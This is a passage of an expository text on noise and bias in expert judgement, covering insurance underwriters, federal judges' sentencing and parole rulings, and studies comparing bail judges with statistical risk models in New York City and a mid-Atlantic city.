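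To measure the scatter, one picks two underwriters at random and divides the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. In an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700. The difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so the gap is 55%. The median gap among the underwriters was also 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%.

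Kahneman recalled in a Freakonomics interview that the company's executives had expected a difference of about 10%. When he and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much expert judgements would vary, the median answer was also 10%.

The surprise may be partly because colleagues seldom see each other's answers to the same problem, and some prefer it that way. Kahneman told a story about a university where two people graded each applicant's essay, and the second could see the first one's grade. When a psychologist suggested hiding the first grade, the staff replied that they had stopped doing that because the graders disagreed too much.

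### Federal judges

The study of judges, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), reports on interviews with American federal judges in late 1979. In its main analysis, 208 judges each sentenced the same 16 invented offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters. Judges received a card with seven facts about each offender, such as age, criminal record and whether he had pleaded guilty. They could impose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine, and they stated how much time the offender should actually serve.

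When judges sentenced the same cases, the average prison term was seven years. Two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise*, written by two of the book's authors. All the judges agreed on prison in only three of the 16 cases, according to a University of Chicago podcast. In one case the average term was 8.5 years, but the longest was life.

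Seven facts are far fewer than a judge has in court, and Clancy and colleagues accept that more information might have reduced the disagreement. They doubt it would have helped much, because earlier research found that people who decide sentences and parole use only about five factors. Still, they treat their figures as indicators of disagreement, not precise measures of what happens in real courts.

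Two judges almost never decide the same case in real courts. But where cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, as in the bail courts described above, large differences in their decisions must come mostly from the judges. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum decisions in this way. One judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88% in the Miami immigration court. These are the extremes, so they exaggerate how much two typical judges differ, but they show how much an applicant's chances could depend on which of these two judges heard the case.

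### Why scatter adds to error

Scatter can be harmful even when the errors cancel out on average. An insurer that charges one client too much and another too little loses the first client and loses money on the second. A short derivation shows how much scatter contributes to total error.

Let t be the true value in some case and x the judgement of one expert, so that her error is e = x − t. The bias b is the average of e over all the experts. Noise is the standard deviation of e, a measure of how far the errors typically lie from their average. Each error can be split into two parts:

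e = b + (e − b).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the experts gives

average of e² = b² + 2b × average of (e − b) + average of (e − b)².

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average always cancel. The last term is the square of the noise. Therefore

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Reducing noise improves accuracy by the same amount however large the bias is. An audit can measure noise without knowing the right answer, t, because a different t would shift all the errors equally and leave the distances between them unchanged.

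Suppose an expert estimates insurance claims with a bias of $1,000 and noise of $4,000. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, her mean squared error is 1² + 4² = 17. A consistent rule with a bias of $2,000 and no noise has a mean squared error of 2² = 4, which is less than a quarter of hers even though its bias is twice as large.

The rule loses its advantage if the company can afford enough experts. Averaging n independent estimates divides the squared noise by n but doesn't change the bias they share. With six such experts, the error is 1 + 16/6, or about 3.7, slightly less than the rule's. Kahneman stresses that the experts must judge independently, because people who talk first tend to repeat each other's errors.

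The example's result also depends on how errors are counted. Squaring makes an error of 4 count 16 times as much as an error of 1, which favours the consistent rule. If errors counted in proportion to their size, the rule would still do better, but by less. Its average error would be 2, against about 3.3 for the expert if her errors follow a bell curve. Both measures treat overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. That is doubtful in bail decisions, where a false alarm and a missed danger harm different people in different ways.

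Steve Levitt, the economist who interviewed Kahneman for Freakonomics, questioned whether noise matters much in sentencing. He said he would hardly mind a random sentence between three and seven years instead of a guaranteed five, since a shorter sentence would please him about as much as a longer one would upset him. Kahneman answered that for most people justice requires the same sentence for the same crime. This argument is about fairness, so it would hold even if the variation did no other harm.

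A less obvious assumption is that the rule's error is the same in every case. Suppose the rule is 5 too high in half the cases and 5 too low in the other half. It always gives the same answer to the same case, so it has no noise, and its average bias is zero. Yet its mean squared error is 25, which is worse than the expert's. A risk model that leaves out an important fact can err this way, with scores too low for defendants who have some dangerous trait and too high for those who don't. The model would still get a perfect result in an audit that only compares repeated judgements of the same case.

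Noise in an estimate, like bias, changes a decision only if it moves the estimate across the cutoff. For a defendant whose risk is close to the cutoff, noise can make the decision almost random.

### Three kinds of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into parts with different causes. Level noise is the difference in average severity between experts, as between a strict judge and a lenient one. Pattern noise comes from experts' different responses to particular cases, as when one judge is hard on robbers and another on fraudsters. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review, notes that they count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, but treating the two separately is simpler.

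In an invented example, two judges each sentence the same robber and the same fraudster, then sentence both again some weeks later, after forgetting their first answers. The figures are years in prison.

| | Robber, first time | Robber, second time | Fraudster, first time | Fraudster, second time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 11 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

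The judges' averages each lie 1 year from the joint average of 7, so the level noise is 1. If that were the only difference, Judge B would give both offenders 2 years more than Judge A. In fact B gives the robber 2 years less on average and the fraudster 6 years more. Each judge's typical sentence for each offender is therefore 2 years away from what the averages alone would predict, and this is the pattern noise. Each single sentence also lies 1 year from what that judge typically gives that offender, so the occasion noise is 1. The squares add up in the same way as before:

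total noise² = 1² + 2² + 1² = 6.

In the study of federal judges, the facts on the cards accounted for 45% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in prison terms. Differences in the judges' average severity accounted for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, and about 23 of those 34 points came from judges responding differently to particular facts, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Level noise and pattern noise were about equally large. Each judge saw each card only once, so Clancy and colleagues could not measure occasion noise, and some of the seemingly lasting differences between judges may have been temporary.

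The distinction helps to explain why studies of real sentences often report much smaller gaps. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared federal judges with similar caseloads in 1986 and 1987, and found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. On the invented cases, the gap was half the average sentence. Comparing averages measures only level noise, because a judge who is harsh on robbers and lenient with fraudsters can have the same average as a colleague who does the opposite.

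### Parole before and after meals

Occasion noise is the hardest kind to measure outside an experiment. A judge does not normally decide the same case twice, so researchers have looked for irrelevant events that seem to change decisions. The most famous example is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso studied 1,112 parole rulings by eight judges in Israel. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of each session and almost never at the end. Many readers concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

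This follows only if the prisoners at the end of a session had cases as strong as those at the start. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard learned from people involved in the hearings that the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each group the prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation.

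Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation in 2016. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, about seven minutes against five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore tend to hear the likely refusals last. His simulations showed that this planning could make the success rate fall during a session even if hunger had no effect. Meals may still have influenced the judges, but probably much less than originally estimated.

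A similar claim about the weather has held up less well. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, cite a study which reported that American immigration judges were 7% less likely to rule for the applicant when it was ten degrees hotter outside. Holger Spamann reanalysed the study in 2022 and found errors in the data and coding, and no such effect in a larger sample. Ludwig and Mullainathan also cite evidence that judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. The mix of cases is less likely to explain that result, because a surprise defeat doesn't change who is due in court. But 6% is small compared with the gaps between experts in the two audits.

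Showing the same expert the same evidence twice is a more reliable test. Strategy+business reports that fingerprint examiners have changed their conclusions about the same prints when they saw them again weeks later. So occasion noise is real, but it would be a mistake to attribute any particular override to hunger.

### Disagreement that is not error

The definition of noise as *unwanted* scatter leaves open who decides what is unwanted. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* asks why, when a lenient judge and an average judge differ, the lenient one should count as noisy. TRAC, a research organisation that collects court records, likewise warns in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* that a difference between judges is not in itself an unwarranted disparity.

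Some of the disagreement among the federal judges came from different aims. Interviewers asked each judge about the main goal of the sentence in four of the 16 cases, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the 16. Judges tended to give longer terms when they wanted to keep the offender off the streets and shorter terms when they wanted to reform him. They named their goals after choosing the sentences, so some may have been justifying a number they had already picked. But their general views also predicted how severe they were. Opinions about the purpose of punishment and how well the system achieves it, together with political ideology, region and similar factors, accounted for about 40% of the variation in judges' average prison terms.

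When choosing between experts and risk models, it matters whether judges disagree because of their philosophies or their moods, even though an offender may find five extra years equally unfair in either case. A model that predicts new crimes cannot settle how much punishment a robber deserves. A strict judge and a lenient one can also estimate the same risk and decide differently, so an audit meant to support the use of a risk model should ask experts for probabilities as well as decisions.

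Experts can also differ for good reason when one has information the others lack. If one doctor has examined a patient and another has only read the chart, their estimates will probably differ, and forcing them to agree could throw away what the first doctor learned. A written audit avoids this problem by giving everyone the same file. But it also leaves out what an expert learns in person, which is the main reason for having her there, so it cannot show whether that information would have made up for her noise.

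Comparing estimates with what later happened can separate useful variation from noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), by Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, does this with data from forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, in which volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events. Their statistical model splits forecasters' performance into three parts. Bias is a tendency to give estimates that are too high or too low on average, information is variation in the estimates that is correlated with the outcome, and noise is variation that isn't.

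Some of the volunteers had received short training in reasoning about probabilities, meant largely to counter psychological biases. Satopää and colleagues found that the training made their forecasts more accurate, but mainly by reducing noise. Noise reduction also played a large part in the gains from putting forecasters into teams and from picking out the most talented.

This is good evidence that noise reduces accuracy and that people can learn to be less noisy without using a formula to make the decision. It is less clear that training would help judges as much, because the forecasters answered questions whose outcomes were known within months, and bail judges rarely get such feedback. The split into three parts also depends on the assumptions of the statistical model.

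### Consistent models, arbitrary scores

Sentencing guidelines reduced disagreement between federal judges. Congress passed a law in 1984 that led to fixed ranges for federal sentences, and Anderson and colleagues found that the gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17% to about 11% in the early years of the guidelines. The disparity doubled after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, according to strategy+business. But closer agreement doesn't show that the sentences were better, because judges who follow a range that is too harsh will agree with each other and all be wrong. Some of the variation may also have moved from judges to prosecutors. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that prosecutors choose the charges and negotiate the plea bargains, and a comparison of judges would not pick up differences between prosecutors.

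Risk models can also disagree about the same case. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, writes that algorithms eliminate noise and that this prevents unequal treatment and reduces errors. A single model does give consistent scores, but it also repeats any error wherever agencies use it. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* adds that a model trained on noisy human decisions may copy their quirks. Training also often involves some randomness, so the same data can produce different models. Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still give the same person very different scores. Her score then depends on which model the agency happened to pick, much as a defendant's sentence depends on the judge.

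Whether this affects decisions depends on how people use the scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions season. They built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and the same kinds of facts, but one was trained on the previous year's applications and the other on those of the previous two years. The models had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on past applications not used in training. For each of 19,545 new applications, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random. The officers did not know which model had produced it.

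The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants (14,305 people), and the scores differed most often for those in the middle of the range. Among these applicants, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown to officers and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance, and it did not grow steadily as the two scores got further apart. If the officers had simply followed the score, they would have admitted the first group clearly more often.

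The experiment's margin of error allows for an advantage of about one percentage point, which would be substantial where only about four in a hundred applicants get in. The experiment also does not show that the officers' judgements were consistent, because the researchers did not have several officers judge the same application independently.

Lee and colleagues also cannot tell why the scores made so little difference. The officers may have taken them seriously but treated small differences as unimportant, or they may have mostly ignored them. Either habit would protect applicants from an arbitrary choice between models, but officers who ignored the scores would also have lost any useful information in them. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and never used it as a cutoff. If it had automatically rejected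 everyone below a certain score, the choice between two equally defensible models would have decided the outcome for every applicant whose two scores fell on opposite sides of the cutoff.

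## Bail in New York City: judges compared with a model they never saw

A noise audit can show that judges disagree, but not whether a risk model would do better. That comparison requires knowing what defendants did after the decision. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) attempted it for bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They built a risk model from old court records and estimated what would have happened if it had decided the cases. Unlike the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the New York judges never saw the model's scores, so their disagreements with it were not overrides.

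### The law, the data and the model

Under New York law at the time, judges in bail hearings could consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, whereas most other states also let judges consider danger to the public. The researchers therefore trained their model to predict failure to appear. They call this outcome "crime" for convenience, and many summaries repeat the word, so readers can easily miss that the main figures concern missed court dates.

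The records cover arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Many cases needed no bail decision, for example because the court closed them at the first hearing. Excluding these left 758,027 cases. An earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), gives the details, with figures that differ slightly from the published ones. Judges released about 74% of defendants. Of those released, 15% failed to appear in court and 26% were arrested on a new charge before their case ended.

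The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has missed court before, and assigns each final group a probability. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. This lets the model account for combinations of facts, such as a prior record that matters more at one age than another. The model uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier failures to appear, but not race.

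On 110,938 cases set aside for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.707, well within the range of the pretrial tools described earlier. Whether a model with this modest score could help depends on how well judges already rank defendants by risk, since even a weak model would greatly improve on releasing people at random. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, also did better than the judges, but the gains from the boosted trees were about 25% larger.

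The judges did have some statistical help from a local non-profit, which gave them a recommendation based on six questions, such as whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and a full-time occupation. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared their model with judges who had a crude checklist but seem to have given it only modest attention.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. This suggests that the judges made a mistake but doesn't prove it on its own, because they may have known how risky these defendants were and still thought jail too harsh.

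### Selective labels in numbers

Because of the selective-labels problem, we can't show that judges rank defendants wrongly just by counting failures among the people the model would release. Some of those people were in jail, so we don't know whether they would have failed if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the danger with gang tattoos. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose 100 young defendants have identical records, but 20 of them have a gang tattoo, which the judge can see and the court does not record. She jails those 20 and releases the other 80, of whom 8 miss court. If she had released the 20 with tattoos, 12 of them would have missed court.

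A researcher who has only the records sees that 10% of the people released failed, and assumes that the people in jail would have failed at the same rate. He concludes that a model could release all 100 people with 10 failures, when there would actually be 20. The judge therefore looks needlessly strict, although she had good private information and used it well.

This problem arises only when the model would release someone whom the judge jailed. If the model would jail someone whom the judge released, the actual outcome is on record, and the outcome under the model is also known because a person in jail cannot miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues built their main test around this.

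### Using lenient judges to test strict ones

Like the study of Miami and Philadelphia, the test relies on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. It works as follows:

1. The researchers compared cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, which went to whichever judge was on duty.
2. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, the second group 76.3% and the strictest 60.6%.
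3. They took everyone whom the most lenient group had released and moved people to jail on paper, starting with the highest predicted risk, until only 76.3% of defendants remained free.
4. They counted the failures to appear among those still free and compared them with the failures among the people whom the second group had really released.

Only about a third of the second group's additional detentions came from the riskiest 12% of defendants. The rest came from the whole range, including people with very low predicted risk, and the stricter groups behaved in much the same way. If the second group of judges simply had less tolerance for risk, they would have jailed the riskiest of the people their lenient colleagues released, and all their additional detentions could have come from that 12%.

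The second group's extra detentions reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. That is only slightly more than the reduction of about 8% that would have come from jailing the same number of released defendants at random, which would have left fewer people free to miss court. Detaining the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced failures by 20.1%.

On average, the four stricter groups of judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient group and had 18.7% fewer failures. By following the model's ranking, they could have had 32.9% fewer failures, or the same 18.7% reduction with about half as many additional people in jail. That half applies only to the people they jailed beyond what lenient judges would have, a much smaller group than everyone they jailed. Sunstein's *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023) wrongly takes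 it to mean that strict judges could jail half as many people as they now do.

The procedure leaves every detention by the lenient judges in place, so it compares stricter judges with a combination of lenient judges and the model. The combination's advantage could therefore come from the lenient judges, if they were unusually good at spotting dangerous people from facts outside the record. If so, the people they released should have been safer than people with the same records whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on defendants whom the lenient judges had released. It accurately predicted the failure rates of the stricter judges' defendants, which it would not have done if the lenient judges had this skill.

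### What the model might have achieved

The best-known figures come from a simulation of a larger change, in which the model ranks all defendants by risk and only the riskiest go to jail. Failures to appear would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the number of people in jail could have fallen by up to 41.9% without any increase in failures to appear. The model did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases.

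This simulation does release people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The same assumption fails in the tattoo example. To test how much the results depended on it, they considered a worst case in which every defendant jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. The model would still have reduced failures to appear by about 14%, or jailing by about 18.5%. Much of the benefit remains because it comes mainly from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are known.

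The researchers found a similar pattern in records of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large American counties. In this case, the model predicted whether a defendant would either miss a court date or be arrested again. Using it could have reduced such misconduct by 18.8% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced jailing by 24.5% with no increase in misconduct. The records did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not compare lenient and strict judges, and these figures depend more heavily on the filled-in outcomes.

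### Aims the model does not predict

A judge can also disagree with the model because she has other goals. Suppose she expects a mother of small children to miss court but releases her anyway to keep the family together. In the data, this looks like a bad prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "omitted payoff bias" for the error that arises when a model seems better than the expert because the comparison leaves out part of what the expert was trying to achieve.

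The most obvious other goal is public safety, which New York judges may have considered regardless of the law. But the people who miss court dates also tend to be the ones who commit new crimes. Jailing defendants according to their predicted risk of failing to appear would also have reduced new arrests by 11% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13%. A model trained to predict those three crimes could have reduced arrests for them by 57%.

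Judges may also have wanted to limit the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. These groups made up 88.9% of people jailed under the judges' decisions and 90.1% under the model's. When the researchers adjusted the rule so that neither group's share could rise, it kept almost all of the gain. If the city had used the model to jail fewer people instead, 40.8% fewer Black and 44.6% fewer Hispanic defendants would have been jailed, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019).

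Family circumstances and jobs are harder to rule out, because the data do not include them. Kleinberg and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Their decisions agreed with the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have had no reason to change. This is rather weak evidence, since judges might follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

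Researchers could more simply ask judges for their predictions, but they rarely have. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe one exception. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought each of 960 offenders was to commit new crimes. The correlation between these predictions and what happened over the next 20 years was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These were sentencing cases, but the judges were only predicting, so other aims cannot explain the weak correlation.

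### The imitation judge

Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second model to predict whether a judge would jail someone with a given record. Its training data did not include who came back to court, so it could only reproduce the judges' usual decisions. The researchers used it as they had used the risk model, to choose which defendants to jail from among those the lenient judges had released.

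| Who picks the additional people to jail | Fall in failures to appear when the second group's number of additional people go to jail | Additional jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The second group of judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| The imitation of the judges | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| The risk model | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The imitation of the judges made better decisions than the judges did. It uses only the recorded facts, so for each kind of record it gives the judges' average response, in which the effects of private information and irrelevant cues largely cancel out. Judges who depart from that average must be reacting to something outside the record. If that were mostly useful private information, their decisions would be better than the imitation's. Their decisions were worse, so on balance these departures did more harm than good.

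This result is what we would expect if noise were a large part of the problem. Averaging could also explain it, because an average over many judges can be better than any one of them. To test this, the researchers built separate imitations of individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. These also did better than the real judges. An imitation of one judge keeps her general severity and her habits in weighing recorded facts, so it mainly removes her inconsistency from case to case and her reactions to things the court did not record.

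Some of those reactions may not be noise. In later work that Sunstein describes, Ludwig and Mullainathan found that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed in their mugshots, or who had wide, heavy faces. If most judges react to a face in the same way, a noise audit will miss the error, because it measures disagreement. The imitation also leaves this error out, because it has no photographs. Its success therefore shows that unrecorded influences make judges' decisions worse on balance, but not how much of the harm comes from moods and how much from shared prejudices about appearance.

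It also doesn't show that private information is always useless, since some excellent exceptions could be hidden among many bad ones, as in the broken-leg example.

### Too much weight on the current charge

The table also shows a gap between the imitation of the judges and the risk model. Both use only recorded facts, so noise in individual decisions cannot explain this gap. The judges must habitually give some of those facts the wrong weight.

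In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, Sunstein (2019) attributes the judges' errors mainly to "Current Offense Bias", their tendency to give the current charge too much weight. Judges treat high-risk people as low-risk when the charge is minor, and low-risk people as high-risk when it is serious. For example, a judge might release a man charged with shoplifting who has often missed court dates, but jail someone with a clean record who faces a serious charge. Sunstein considers this bias related to availability bias. It is also consistent with salience, since the charge is the reason for the hearing and stands out more than the rest of the record.

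The explanation is plausible, but Sunstein relies heavily on a pattern that, as he notes, Kleinberg and colleagues describe in only two sentences. A judge might also be lenient with shoplifters because she thinks jail is too harsh for the offence, however likely they are to miss court. Her leniency would then reflect a different aim rather than a bad prediction, although New York law did not allow for that aim.

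### Rambachan's test

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with a method that allows for such differences in aims. Each judge may have her own view of how bad it is to jail someone needlessly, and may use any private information. The method tests whether any combination of aims and private information could explain her decisions if her beliefs about risk were accurate.

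The test looks for groups of defendants whom a judge released even though they were riskier than others she jailed. Suppose she jails everyone whose risk she puts above some cutoff. If her beliefs are accurate, any group she releases will have an average failure rate at or below the cutoff, and any group she jails would have had one at or above it. So a group she releases should never fail more often than a group she jails would have.

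We can't observe how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released, but we can use lenient judges' records to estimate an upper limit. In an invented example, lenient judges release 95 of every 100 low-risk defendants, and 8 of them miss court. Even if the 5 in jail would all have missed court too, the total would be 13 per 100. A stricter judge, who sees similar people, releases 80 of every 100, and 6 of them miss court. So at most 7 of the 20 she jails, or 35%, would have missed court. If 45% of the high-risk people she releases miss court, she has made a mistake, however much risk she is willing to accept. She could have jailed some of those high-risk people and released the same number of low-risk people instead, and fewer defendants would have missed court.

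The test works only if some recorded facts affect the judge's view of risk without affecting what she wants. If she can apply a different risk cutoff to every kind of defendant, any set of decisions can look sensible. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, therefore ran the test several times on the 25 busiest judges, letting the cutoff vary with the defendant's race, with race and age, or with race and whether the charge was a felony.

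Between 20% and 32% of the judges failed the test, after a correction for the failures expected by chance when many judges are tested. The highest figure came from the version that allowed a different cutoff for felonies. Stricter treatment of serious charges therefore cannot explain all the mistakes, though the line between felonies and other crimes is a crude measure of seriousness. Rambachan reports "at least 20%" because a judge who passes may still make mistakes that the test cannot detect.

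These judges reacted too little to the difference in risk between the safest and the most dangerous defendants. Their clearest mistakes all involved people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. For defendants in between, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate beliefs about risk. Most of the largest mistakes involved Black defendants.

In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan simulated two policies for judges who fail. The first used a statistical rule only for defendants at the extremes of risk, where these judges made their mistakes. It was never worse than leaving the decisions to the judges, and it improved the outcome by up to 20% on a measure that combines failures to appear with the number of people in jail. The second replaced all of these judges' decisions with the rule, which could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to each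 kind of error.

The likely reason is that a rule removes good judgement along with bad. When predicted risk is very high or very low, the recorded facts are such strong evidence that private information would rarely change the right decision. In the middle range they are weaker evidence, and what the judge sees in court may matter more. The comparison is also deliberately cautious. It uses the lowest value for each policy that is compatible with the data, so a loss of 25% is a possibility rather than a best estimate. Still, the result weakens the inference from "the model predicts better than the judges" to "the model should decide every case".

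### From a simulation to a working tool

All these gains assume that someone always acts on the model's ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges would keep the final say, and they described a possible tool that would warn judges only when they were about to release someone at very high risk, much as a car warns a driver who drifts out of lane. If judges obeyed every warning, the share of defendants jailed would rise by one percentage point and failures to appear would fall by nearly 5%. Old records cannot show how often judges would obey the warnings, or whether the ones they ignored would be the ones that should be ignored.

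In 2019, New York passed reforms that ended bail and pretrial detention in more than nine out of ten misdemeanour and nonviolent felony cases, according to the Center for Court Innovation (2021). Judges now decide about a different set of defendants under different rules, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open how far their findings still apply. The city has also adopted a new risk tool. A study reported by Hell Gate, a local news site, found that judges often set bail when the tool recommended release, and did so more often for Black and Hispanic defendants.

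Many tools used elsewhere are built much less carefully than the New York model. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both helped build that model, write that some have proved no more accurate than judges and others have had no effect on outcomes. They cite a review of 19 tools for prisons and probation that found their predictive power "moderate at best". COMPAS, a well-known commercial tool for predicting reoffending, seems to rest largely on human judgements about which facts matter, and is not a machine-learning model.

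They call such algorithms "fragile" because a few bad design choices can ruin them. Developers often choose to predict an outcome that covers only part of what the judge must consider, which is a bigger problem in sentencing than in bail. They also tend to test their models only on people whose outcomes they know, so they never find out whether the model would improve on the judges' decisions. They give little thought to how judges will use the score. Agencies that buy these tools rarely have the expertise to notice such faults, and regulation gives sellers little reason to fix them.

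Ludwig and Mullainathan blame poor construction rather than machine learning itself. They helped develop the tool that New York adopted, so they have some stake in that view, but the contrast with their own study supports it. Most of the work in that study came after the model was finished and dealt with the missing outcomes and the judges' other aims. When a court buys a tool without such checks, neither the court nor its judges have good reason to assume that the New York results apply to that tool.

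## Bail in a mid-Atlantic city: what judges' overrides achieved

Unlike the New York judges, the judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied saw risk scores and a recommendation, and could depart from both. The study is therefore the most direct measurement of what overrides achieve. The 2023 working paper, which gives the detailed figures, and the 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* report the same main results.

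### The judges and their instructions

The city began giving judges risk scores in the mid-2000s, earlier than almost anywhere else in the United States. The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool uses a simple points system. It adds points for facts such as pending charges, earlier convictions and being on probation, then converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention if the score for risk of a new arrest is 6, whatever the other score is. It did so in about 16% of cases and recommended release in the rest, usually with regular check-ins.

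The report also includes facts that the model doesn't use. The defendant in the sample report is homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. The model recommended release, but a pretrial officer recommended a harsher decision because the defendant seemed to threaten other people's safety, showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges. A judge who jails this defendant may be using good private information or reacting to a disturbing story.

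Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attends. So the researchers could see most of what the judges saw, which was not possible in New York.

The law lets these judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. By that standard, a judge decides better than the model if she releases the same share of defendants as the model would, with less misconduct among those released.

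Judges overrode the model's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention. The recommendation still influenced their decisions. The share of defendants released drops by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

These override rates depend partly on who could pay bail, because Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if he got out before trial, including by paying bail. Of the defendants released against a recommendation to detain, 82% had been given money bail. Some judges may have wanted those defendants in jail but set bail too low to keep them there. Other defendants went to jail because the judge, whose report contained nothing about their finances, set bail that he wrongly thought they could pay.

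### Separating skill from leniency

The study calculates one number for each judge j:

Δ(j) = M(j) − M(s(j)).

M(j) is the misconduct rate among the defendants judge j released. The cutoff s(j) is set so that releasing everyone with a risk score at or below it would release the same share of defendants as she did, and M(s(j)) is the misconduct rate among that group. If Δ is positive, releasing defendants by risk score would have led to a lower misconduct rate than her decisions did.

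The model's estimated results at different release rates show why the comparison has to hold the release rate fixed.

| Share of defendants released, lowest scores first | Misconduct rate among them |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

The tool's designers chose a cutoff that releases 84.5% of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 13.8%. Suppose a strict judge accepts the model's ranking but releases only 69.4%. She overrides many recommendations, and her misconduct rate is 11.5%. Her rate is lower because she is stricter, not because she is more skilled than the model, so her Δ is zero. Suppose another judge releases 84.5% of her defendants and has a misconduct rate of 16%. Her Δ is 2.2 percentage points because she jails the same share of defendants as the model would have but chooses them less well.

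Like the difference in accuracy in Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, Δ is a net figure and can hide some good overrides.

### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

A judge's own misconduct rate is on record, but the model's is not, because the model would have released some people whom judges jailed. Angelova and colleagues deal with these selective labels by using the fact that cases in the same shift and period go to judges more or less at random:

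1. They choose a risk-score cutoff and keep only the defendants at or below it.
2. For each judge, they calculate what share of these defendants she released, and what share of those released got into trouble.
3. They plot the 62 judges as points, fit a straight line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
4. They repeat this for nine cutoffs and join up the results.

If one judge had released everyone below the cutoff, no outcomes would be missing, and her record would show the true misconduct rate for the whole group. Because defendants were randomly assigned to judges, the other judges' defendants would have behaved the same way on average if they had all been released. The line estimates the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. At low scores it needs little or no extending, because some judges did release everybody.

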